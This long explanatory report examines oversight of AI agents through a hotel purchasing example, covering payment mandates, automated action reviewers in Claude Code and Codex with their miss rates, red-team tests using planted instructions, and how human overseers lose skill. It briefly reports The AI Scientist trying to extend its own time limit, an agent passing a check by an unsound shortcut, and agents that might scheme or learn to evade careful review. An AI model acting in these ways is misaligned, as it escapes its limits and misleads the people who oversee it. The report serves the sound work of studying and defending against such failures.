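Even simple limits need careful programming. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, although the example beside the definition uses 100.50. A developer who enters 1200 to set a €1,200 limit for the linen would allow the agent to spend only €12. The hotel would notice that mistake quickly, but it might not notice the opposite mistake, which would allow the agent to spend €120,000.

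Spending under open mandates adds up, just as small orders below an approval threshold do, so the hotel would still want a limit on total spending at the bank. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent notify users even when it is buying on its own, and that it give them a way to manage their active mandates.

### What AP2 leaves open

The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. AP2's documentation presents signed mandates as a remedy for agents that invent details or misinterpret a request. Mandates work well when the mistake happens after the owner signs, as when an agent tries to buy from a third merchant, but they don't help if the mistake is already in the document, as it was with the polyester sheets.

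AP2's specification also leaves delegation between agents out of scope. It calls delegation conceptually possible but gives no rules for passing on authority. If the purchasing agent handed the job to an agent that specializes in the linen market, the second agent couldn't use the open mandates because they contain the purchasing agent's key.

It also leaves open how to decide a dispute. The mandates and receipts can show who approved what, but AP2 doesn't settle how to use that evidence or how long to keep it. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, says that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need information on what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. For the polyester sheets, AP2's records could provide all three, and they would favour Northgate.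 Whether the hotel must bear the loss depends on payment law and the contracts involved.

The protocol covers only purchases, so it doesn't stop an agent from promising the baker a two-year contract by email. It also depends on the merchant's cooperation. A supplier that doesn't support mandates can return an error, and the agent may then use an ordinary checkout, where nobody checks the owner's signed limits. The hotel should therefore keep any limits its bank can enforce on its own.

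### Standards and adoption in late 2026

AP2 is not yet a finished industry standard. Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, whose members are now working on common rules for agents. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that its payments work would draw on AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related Mastercard framework. Kaushik describes the two as complementary. AP2 covers how a user's consent is defined and communicated, and Verifiable Intent covers how that consent is represented and verified as evidence.

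According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* calls the two contributions a foundation for the group to evaluate and develop further, so the final standard may differ from version 0.2.

AP2's documentation is weak evidence of commercial use. Its code samples simulate payment providers, so a developer can watch the mandates work without moving money. According to its FAQ, users will really delegate purchases to agents in the "near future".

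Other groups are also writing rules. Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* reports that EMVCo, the technical body behind the EMV card specifications, has published a framework for card payments by agents and invited comments until 30 September. The payments company Ant International launched its Agentic Mobile Protocol in April 2026. The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa* reports that ten digital wallets, including AlipayHK and GCash, are integrating the protocol in the first phase of a wider launch.

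Meta and the software company Sierra are developing a Personal Agent Protocol that would let customers choose whether their agent can only read an account or also change it. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* lists payments and more detailed limits among possible later additions.

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because that probably won't happen. If Weber supports one protocol and Northgate another, the hotel's owner may have to express the same limits twice, and the two versions may not mean exactly the same thing.

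### A mandate for the whole deployment

The linen mandate covers one purchase, but the hotel also needs limits on the agent's emails, invoices and access to data. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide produced with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile for setting such limits. According to the guide, companies can increasingly describe what an agent is capable of, but often have no consistent way to decide what it is authorised to do.

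A company first writes a general policy for all its agents. It then writes a seven-section profile for each deployment, which turns the policy into a mandate for that deployment. If the hotel used the same software to order supplies and to answer guests' questions, it would need two profiles, because the two jobs involve different data and different risks.

| Section of the profile | What it records | What the hotel might enter |
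|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's job, its boundaries and the person responsible | Orders supplies but never hires staff; the manager is responsible |
| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, data and jurisdictions | Twelve suppliers, the stock system, one mailbox and one payment account |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with a check for each consequential one | Repeat orders permitted; new suppliers need approval; sending out guest data prohibited |
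| D. Controls and enforcement | How the systems enforce those limits | Bank limits, restricted logins and a tested off switch |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The tests an agent must pass before release or before it gains more authority | 300 correct orders before the approval threshold rises |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent does, what goes wrong and what changes | A duplicate payment in May and a new model in June |
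| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the deployment and when they must review it | The owner's approval, with a review on 30 September |

The company completes the profile in three phases. First it defines the job and the agent's authority, and designs the controls and tests. Then it builds the controls and tries the agent in a copy of its systems, where a mistake can't do irreversible damage. After release, it monitors the agent and revises the profile when the evidence or the job changes. A deployment must meet set requirements at the end of each phase, or it goes back for more work.

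Section C includes a register of consequential events, such as payments and messages that could commit the company. For each event, the company records why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check it needs, who approves it and where to escalate problems. The check may be an approval gate, but the World Economic Forum also accepts fixed rules in code, particularly when an agent acts too often for people to review every action. A profile can therefore combine limits with human approval.

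The technical controls in section D must enforce every boundary on the agent's authority. The hotel's original mandate would not meet this requirement, because it required the agent to ask before accepting a price rise above 10%, but the bank couldn't detect such a rise. The owner could add software that compares each invoice with the last price paid, or require approval for every invoice from suppliers whose prices change often.

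The profile also covers the cost of running the agent. An agent that calls its language model repeatedly can run up a large computing bill, so the World Economic Forum suggests spending caps and limits on the cost of each task. Without them, the hotel's agent might spend €30 on computing to save €4 on towels.

The guide gives a rule for delegation between agents, which AP2 leaves open. If one agent passes work to another, the second may do only what both have permission to do. For example, if the purchasing agent can spend €500 and asks a linen specialist with a €5,000 limit to place an order, the specialist can spend only €500 on that job. However, the guide warns that agents may together breach a company's policy even if each has passed its own tests.

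The World Economic Forum calls the profile an early contribution towards a standard. The guide draws on workshops and interviews with practitioners but includes no measured results, so it doesn't show whether companies with profiles have fewer bad purchases. The work could also burden a small business. The guide assigns tasks to risk officers, engineers and subject experts, most of whom a forty-room hotel doesn't have. But companies can include less detail when the risk is low, and the hotel's owner could probably fit her version on two pages.

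She should include instructions for retiring the agent. Its logins expire on 30 September, but someone must still remove its stored payment details, cancel any automatic orders and take over the ones the hotel needs. Otherwise the hotel may not get its bread on 1 October.

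## The view that an automated reviewer should check actions and refer exceptions to people

The hotel's bank can refuse a payment above €500, but it can't read the agent's emails and notice that the agent has promised the baker a two-year contract. The manager would notice if she had time to read every message. Supporters of automated review would give the job of reading them to a second AI system, which would let ordinary messages through, block dangerous ones and refer the hard cases to her.

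### The case for a reviewer that doesn't tire

A manager with an hour to spare can check 30 of the agent's 1,500 daily actions. An automated reviewer can check every action that might do harm, without tiring, and the manager can then spend her hour on the exceptions it refers to her.

A reviewer that understands language can also apply rules that ordinary software can't. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write in plain English for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the product's built-in controls. An automated count found a matching control for only about 17% of the rules, and human checks suggested the true figure was lower. For example, "never commit secrets" tells the agent not to save passwords into shared code. Whether an action breaks that rule depends on the file's contents, which the built-in permissions don't inspect. The hotel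 owner's "sensible prices" is a similar case.

An automated check costs much less than a minute of the manager's time, so *c* in the earlier rule for when to ask is small. The check might also catch a bad payment of €480, which the bank's limit would not.

Supporters add that the alternative is often no review at all. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before most edits and commands, which many developers find tiresome. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. An imperfect automated reviewer would be an improvement for those users, even if a careful person would do better.

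### How auto mode checks an action

Auto mode is the Claude Code setting that replaces the human approver with an automated reviewer, itself one of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes most of the process:

1. Fixed rules apply first. Anthropic lets a company forbid particular actions, and Claude Code blocks those before the reviewer considers them.
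2. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode suspends very broad permissions because they would let the most damaging commands skip the reviewer.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead. Developers can inspect and undo them later with version control, which keeps a record of changes.
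4. Other actions go to the reviewer, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast first check answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
5. If the first check flags an action, a slower second check looks at the same information again and reasons through it before deciding.
6. If the second check blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code stops and asks a person. If it is running where nobody can answer, it ends the run.

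The reviewer starts with more than twenty rules for blocking actions, such as those that destroy or leak data, weaken security, use untrusted outside systems, or interfere with shared work. It also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question doesn't count as an instruction. If the hotel's manager asked "Are we low on soap?", a reviewer with these rules shouldn't treat her question as permission to buy any.

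Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which block some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even when the user has given permission. A user who still wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own actions, and the results because they may contain planted instructions. In a test where the reviewer also received this material, it missed more actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It missed the fewest when it saw only the agent's actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

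A drawback of this is that the reviewer often can't trace a detail to its source. With the €20,000 kitchen invoice, it would see the owner's instruction to pay for the refit and a payment to an account she had never mentioned, but not the email announcing the new bank details. It might still block the payment because the account was unfamiliar, and the email couldn't influence that decision. A separate scan checks what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspicious text.

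Auto mode also reviews tasks that one agent delegates to another, which the Agent Payments Protocol leaves out. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so the reviewer checks the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It checks the second agent's actions again when that agent returns its work.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

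Anthropic published its first error rates in March 2026. Its tests compared the fast check alone with the two checks together.

| Test | Type of error | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | Actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

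The second check greatly reduces the number of actions wrongly blocked, but makes the system somewhat less safe. If the hotel's agent had the same rates, the fast check alone would wrongly block about 128 of its 1,500 daily actions, and both checks together would wrongly block six. OpenAI made a similar choice when it built an automated reviewer for finished code. It accepted that the reviewer would catch slightly fewer problems in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a check that is slow or noisy.

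The 0.4% figure is fairly precise because it comes from thousands of actions, but the 17% figure comes from only 52 and is much less certain. Anthropic gives only the percentage, but 17% of 52 is about nine actions, and the usual 95% confidence interval for nine out of 52 is roughly 9% to 30%. The catch rate could therefore be between about 70% and 91%, even if the 52 actions were a fair sample.

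The dangerous actions in Anthropic's sample probably weren't representative. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or which were flagged afterwards, so the sample left out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. The figures are also getting old, since the reviewer in March was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Anthropic's later documentation gives Claude Sonnet 5 as the default.

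In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Suppose the manager tells the agent to "settle up with the laundry", and the agent tries to pay the whole disputed balance. The reviewer might correctly identify a large payment that the hotel can't easily recover, but treat her message as permission to make it. It might also rely too heavily on a smaller laundry payment that she approved last week.

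Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A longer list of dangerous actions wouldn't help much either, because the reviewer already identified these actions as dangerous. It needed a better way to determine how much the user had agreed to, which is harder for any reviewer when the mandate is vague.

### From preview to default

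Auto mode went from an experiment to the normal setting in less than five months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that an administrator had to approve it first. From 10 July, all Claude Code users could choose it.

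On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. It cited outside tests, a study of 1,053 paid testers and a comparison of production sessions, and reported that auto mode matched or beat manual approval on every measure. Enterprise customers still had to switch it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

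An update on 22 October extended the new default to most other Claude apps on the same three plans, starting the following week. Anthropic promised to email enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. This is closer to the hotel's situation, because people use AI agents for much more than programming. However, Anthropic notes that the safety data in its August article come only from Claude Code. An error rate for software commands is weak evidence of how well a reviewer would judge emails to a baker.

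Auto mode later became the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, including enterprise. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide, confirmed this in a check dated 12 November. Sessions still start in manual mode at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Administrators at other organisations can turn auto mode off.

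Anthropic's advice on high-stakes work changed less than its defaults. In March it said auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems a business and its customers depend on. Its documentation says auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

### Auto-review in Codex

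OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Codex runs commands inside a sandbox, a set of technical limits on what they can reach. By default, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the agent can edit most files in its project and read many others on the computer, but its commands can't use the network. Codex must request approval to do anything beyond these limits.

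With Auto-review switched on, that request goes to a separate agent instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. The hotel could similarly let its agent order freely from approved suppliers within the weekly budget, and have a reviewer consider any request to use another supplier or exceed the budget.

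Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, use 10,000 actions at OpenAI to illustrate how automated review reduces interruptions to people. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of the actions without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three. In manual mode, it would have stopped to ask 720 times. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the proportions depend on the work and on how the company sets up the sandbox.

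The Codex reviewer usually receives more information than auto mode's reviewer. OpenAI gives it relevant tool results and the agent's visible comments, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and lets it look up missing facts. A reviewer like this could read the email about the kitchen supplier's new bank details and recognise a common fraud, but it would also be reading text that a fraudster wrote. Anthropic found that extra material made its own reviewer less accurate, although this may not be true of OpenAI's.

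A user can also overrule a refusal by selecting the exact action and approving one more attempt. That attempt goes back to the reviewer with a note of the user's decision. The reviewer can refuse again if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Codex stops the current piece of work after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews.

In Trębacz and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions, which OpenAI had invented because its normal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. The 83% catch rate for Anthropic's auto mode isn't comparable, because it comes from 52 actions that an agent had actually attempted. OpenAI's reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests to go beyond the sandbox, which is better evidence of how rarely it interrupts people than of how many harmful actions it catches.

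### Builders testing their own reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the agents whose reviewers they tested, so they have an interest in good results. They also choose the test cases and decide what to publish. In their defence, normally only the company that builds an agent can see records of the agent's real sessions, and Anthropic did publish the unflattering 17% figure.

Outside testing helps somewhat. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with deliberately difficult cases, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response. Apollo then tested the strengthened reviewer on new cases that Anthropic had not seen. This version caught about half of the cases the earlier one would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier one would have caught. Across old and new cases, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the cases to make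 the reviewer fail, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions planted in outside material could make an agent harm its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, 5.83% of attempts succeeded, although OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

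This result is limited evidence for the reviewer's effectiveness because the reviewer had very little to prevent. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models on average. The 720 attempts also consisted of 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If only the scenarios count as independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of about 4%, rather than 0.4%.

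Anthropic also commissioned the Trajectory Labs test. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents that year, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate of 81%. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and don't regard the two results as contradictory.

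A hotel owner can't assume that either figure, 17% or 81%, applies to her agent, because her instructions may be vaguer than a programmer's and her agent has fewer ways to cause damage. She would need a test that used purchases, invoices and emails to suppliers.

### Whether the reviewer is independent of the agent

Trębacz and colleagues give a good reason for separating the reviewer from the agent. Builders optimise an agent to complete its task, so it may come to treat the need for approval as an obstacle. A separate reviewer doesn't have to complete that task, and the company can test and improve the reviewer on its own.

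But a separate reviewer may still make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. In auto mode, a Claude model normally reviews the actions of another Claude model. If the usual reviewer isn't available, Anthropic generally falls back on the model running the session, so one model may both propose an action and approve it. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement to review finished code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) explained that the coding and reviewing agents were part of the same Codex model.

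Suppose a reviewer misses 17% of the agent's mistakes when it doesn't share the agent's misunderstandings. If half of the mistakes came from misunderstandings it did share, it would miss all of those and 17% of the rest, or about 59%. The half is an invented figure, but the example shows why a reviewer built on a similar model can catch fewer mistakes than expected.

Anthropic's test captures some of this problem. A Claude model reviewed 52 actions from real Claude sessions, so the 17% already includes misses from any blind spots that the agent and the reviewer shared on those actions. The test can't capture mistakes that everyone overlooked. The hotel could look for such mistakes by listing the errors its bookkeeper finds on Fridays and checking how many the reviewer had allowed.

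It could also use a reviewer from another company. This is technically possible, because *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as the reviewer in an October 2026 comparison. Two companies' models may still miss some of the same problems, especially if they were trained on much of the same text.

Using a different model wouldn't necessarily help with an agent that deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review isn't a defence against this kind of scheming, and recommend other monitoring, such as examining the agent's reasoning.

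### The actions that get through

If one in every thousand of the hotel agent's 1,500 daily actions were harmful, a reviewer that misses 17% of harmful actions would let one through about every four days. Supporters would reply that without a reviewer, three would get through every two days.

The reviewer would also block about six harmless actions a day, so only about one block in six would be justified. After most mistaken blocks, the agent would find another acceptable way to do the job. But most of the cases that reached the manager would be false alarms, and she might start approving them without much thought.

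It can make sense to have both the reviewer and the manager check large payments. With a 0.5% chance that the €20,000 kitchen invoice is fraudulent, the expected loss is €100 if nobody checks it. A reviewer that misses 17% of frauds reduces this to €17. If the manager catches half of the frauds the reviewer misses, asking her saves another €8.50, which is more than the €5 cost of her telephone call. For the €40 soap order, which had a 1% chance of being wrong, asking her would save only about three cents.

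Whether to ask the manager about the invoice depends on the reviewer's miss rate, which is uncertain. If the reviewer misses only 9% of frauds, asking her saves €4.50, slightly less than it costs, but at 30% it saves €15. Both figures assume that she doesn't tend to miss the same frauds as the reviewer. If she does, asking her is worth less, unless her telephone call gives her information the reviewer didn't have.

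Some companies combine automated review with other controls. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who forbid the most dangerous commands and let the automated reviewer judge the rest. One of them uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches to manual approval and checks each review before it goes out.

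## The view that the deploying organisation, not the user, should carry oversight

The engineer at Nuro can switch to manual approval because he controls the settings and understands the code. Many people who oversee an agent do neither. The hotel's bookkeeper didn't choose the purchasing agent, can't change its settings, and checks its work on Fridays between other jobs. If the agent pays a fraudster on Tuesday, the owner may still ask her why she didn't notice.

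Passi and Singh think the owner should first ask what the hotel gave the bookkeeper to help her notice it. They argue that companies rely on users to keep agents safe without giving those users the means to do it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, for example, it assured users that "you're always in control". Passi and Singh warn that such users may become "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the bookkeeper would take blame that belongs partly to the owner, who set the limits, and to the builder, who designed the agent.

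Passi and Singh still want people to oversee agents, but they want builders and deployers to make that possible. Builders should make agents whose work people can inspect and control, and deployers should give reviewers enough time, authority and information.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that overseeing automated systems wears down the skills that oversight requires. If they are right, even a well-equipped reviewer will get worse at the job unless her employer intervenes. Passi co-wrote both works, so neither independently supports the other.

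### Four conditions, tested on the bookkeeper

The hotel's bookkeeper has problems with all four of the conditions that Passi and Singh set for effective oversight.

| Condition | What she needs | What she has on Friday | Who could improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A realistic idea of what the agent does well and how it fails | Nobody has told her that it confuses bottles with cases | The builder and the owner |
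| Observation | A view of the agent's steps that she can follow | Invoices and delivery notes, but not the emails and web pages the agent read | The builder |
| Control | The power to restrict its suppliers, tools or spending | No access to the settings | The owner |
| Intervention | A chance to stop or correct an action in time | The agent paid on Tuesday | The owner |

She would probably miss the polyester sheets, because the invoice and the delivery note would list the same product, quantity and price, and she never saw the owner's request for cotton. Passi and Singh found that builders of the systems they observed concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, while neglecting knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh suggest this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did.

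Some of these problems are easy to fix. If the hotel's suppliers allow thirty days for payment, the agent could order goods at any time but hold ordinary payments until the bookkeeper checks them on Friday. She can't make that change, but the owner can make it in an afternoon.

The argument is even stronger when the user is a customer of a travel site that offers a booking agent. The site chooses the agent, sets its defaults and decides which records to keep, while the customer sees only a chat window. But someone who installs an agent on her own laptop has no separate deployer to rely on, so more of the oversight falls to the agent's builder.

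### Fruit flies and false success

Passi and Singh support their argument with fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether agents, including Claude Code and Codex, can do ordinary research tasks in a way that other scientists would accept. They run the same tasks with different agents and instructions, then examine the results and the logs.

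A later audit found one failure that the results had hidden. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. Its answer was within the permitted margin, so it passed. The team found that the agent had used one fly's speeds for the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the answer as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

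The hotel's agent could make a similar mistake by counting the towels in one cupboard and multiplying by five. It would order the right number as long as the five cupboards happened to hold the same number of towels. The bookkeeper's check wouldn't reveal the problem, because the supplier would deliver what the agent had ordered.

Ryo's example for live monitoring was an agent that labelled whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he could check on a graph that the two lines rose and fell in turn. This is a good way to spot a badly wrong analysis in a few seconds, but he also described an error it can miss. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs and the lines still alternate, but the labels describe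 the wrong moments. A dashboard of the hotel's weekly spending would look equally normal if the agent had matched every invoice to the delivery on the next line.

The laboratory's difficulty with steering, or guiding the agent beforehand, was mainly a disagreement among the scientists. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, but detailed ones cost more to run. Rachel, the project's supervisor, also worried that detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that a good result would reflect the scientists' skill instead of the agent's. Passi and Singh's best example of a failure by an agent comes from outside the laboratory, where The AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit.

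These cases show how agents can fail, but not how often. Passi and Singh report a few episodes from one team, which examined its agents' work after each run instead of watching continuously. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well a person would monitor agents live.

Commerce is also easier than science in one respect. Scientists have to defend their methods, whereas the hotel needs to care how the agent found sixty good cotton sheets at a fair price only if a bad method might lead to a bad purchase next time. But the hotel may receive forged invoices, a kind of deception the laboratory didn't face in studying fruit flies, and it can't rerun a payment as the laboratory can rerun an analysis. The laboratory also had experts who knew roughly what the answer should be and were looking for mistakes. If they were misled when checking the output, a busy bookkeeper doing a similar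 check probably would be too.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

People had difficulty supervising mostly reliable machines long before AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automated whatever they could and left people with the rest, including the emergencies. Ironically, a more advanced system may depend even more on its human operator while giving that person less practice.

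Bainbridge described several ways this happens. Physical skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. After months of only watching a plant, an experienced operator may therefore be out of practice when something goes wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

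Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She thought monitoring was one of the worst kinds of job because it is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility.

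The half-hour limit applies more to a manager watching the agent's activity feed than to a bookkeeper working through a pile of invoices. The loss of practice could affect both. A bookkeeper who ordered the hotel's linen herself for ten years knows what cotton sheets cost and would be suspicious of a very low price, but her successor may have seen only the agent's orders. Bainbridge reported the same concern about automated plants, whose first supervisors had learned to run them by hand. As *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains her point, unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what to look for.

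Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If the builder treats those approvals as evidence of good work and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce plans that discourage careful reading, even if nobody intends this. They present this as a risk and have not measured it.

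*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which maps the risks of agents at work, questions the common assumption that an agent is safer assisting a worker than replacing her. It warns that an assisted worker gradually hands over her professional judgment and bears the harm instead of her employer.

### What researchers have measured

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI software to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues studied procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage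 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The review found no other study that directly tested whether doctors lose skill after using AI.

The comparison wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Some evidence also points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who trained with such software later performed better than those who trained conventionally, although the study included only six doctors.

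Research on pilots suggests that automation weakens the skills an agent's overseer needs most. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. This only partly supports Bainbridge, who expected manual skills to fade too.

Other studies are less directly about oversight. *Brainrot* (2026) describes research in which workers who used AI to learn new skills were worse at answering technical questions about those skills and at identifying the AI's limitations, yet had more confidence in it. That is a reason to worry about the bookkeeper's successor. *Brainrot* and Mitchell and colleagues also cite an experiment that found less connected brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, but this doesn't show that they became worse at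 spotting errors. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) infers skill loss from people's reports of their own confidence in solving problems and checking AI answers, but people might also lose confidence because they have learned how often AI is wrong.

None of these studies measured whether months of supervising an AI agent lower a person's catch rate. That claim is an inference from medicine, aviation and education. It is plausible because an agent that does a whole job leaves its user with less practice than software that points out growths while a doctor works. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that people working with AI are often more capable than people alone, even if they become less capable without it. This offers the hotel limited reassurance, because its bookkeeper needs her own judgment most when the agent is wrong.

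People may also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that may still be changing. This difference makes an agent harder to oversee, but it doesn't mean people can't learn to do it well.

### What the organisation can do

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy, covering deliberate pauses, which decisions need a person, monitoring of reviewers, training, working hours and job design. They drew these from earlier research and added some ideas of their own, but they haven't tested the full set on people who oversee agents.

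A deliberate pause should make the reviewer think before she agrees. The bookkeeper could write down what she expects sixty sheets to cost before she sees the agent's price, or answer a question such as "What would change your mind?" before approving a large payment. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which such pauses reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice, but acknowledge that users may dislike them. The hotel should probably save these pauses for large or unusual purchases.

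Training has to include practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. She thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest spending on training, because they give people the fewest chances to learn on the job. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular work without AI. The bookkeeper could order the linen herself once a month to stay familiar with the prices and suppliers. They also propose enforced breaks and rotation, so she and the manager might take turns reviewing the agent.

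The hotel could check whether this works by planting errors. The owner might add twenty false invoices to the bookkeeper's Friday pile over several months, after making sure the bank can't pay them. If she caught ten, her estimated catch rate would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 70%. That estimate would replace the assumed value of *r* in the earlier rule for when to ask, at least for errors like the planted ones. If her catch rate fell over time, the owner would have reason to give her a break or more training.

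Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Planted invoices could have the same effect if the bookkeeper thought they were the agent's own mistakes, so the owner should tell her about the practice and reveal each one after the test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge their performance. The tests would leave the bookkeeper worse off if the owner used a low score to blame her for a bad payment.

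The reviewer also needs time and authority. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who may stop an agent, withdraw its logins, inspect its records or challenge its results. They also want this work to be part of a person's job instead of being added to a full workload. Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer shouldn't benefit from the output she approves. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on low costs is a poor choice to review an unusually cheap supplier.

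In a larger company, several groups can share the work. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) assigns policy and escalation rules to senior decision-makers, testing and monitoring to product teams, and data protection and incident plans to security and privacy staff. Employees who use the agent's output report the problems they see. At the hotel, the owner and an outside IT contractor would have to cover most of these jobs.

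Passi and Singh recommend that deployers secure audit rights before they adopt an agent. The contract should give them access to the relevant logs after an incident, allow an independent assessment, and specify how long the builder must keep records. The organisation should also decide in advance what counts as an incident. Passi and Singh would include security breaches, unauthorised tool use, and results that an agent reached by an unsound method. The hotel could then record the cupboard mistake even if that week's order happened to be right.

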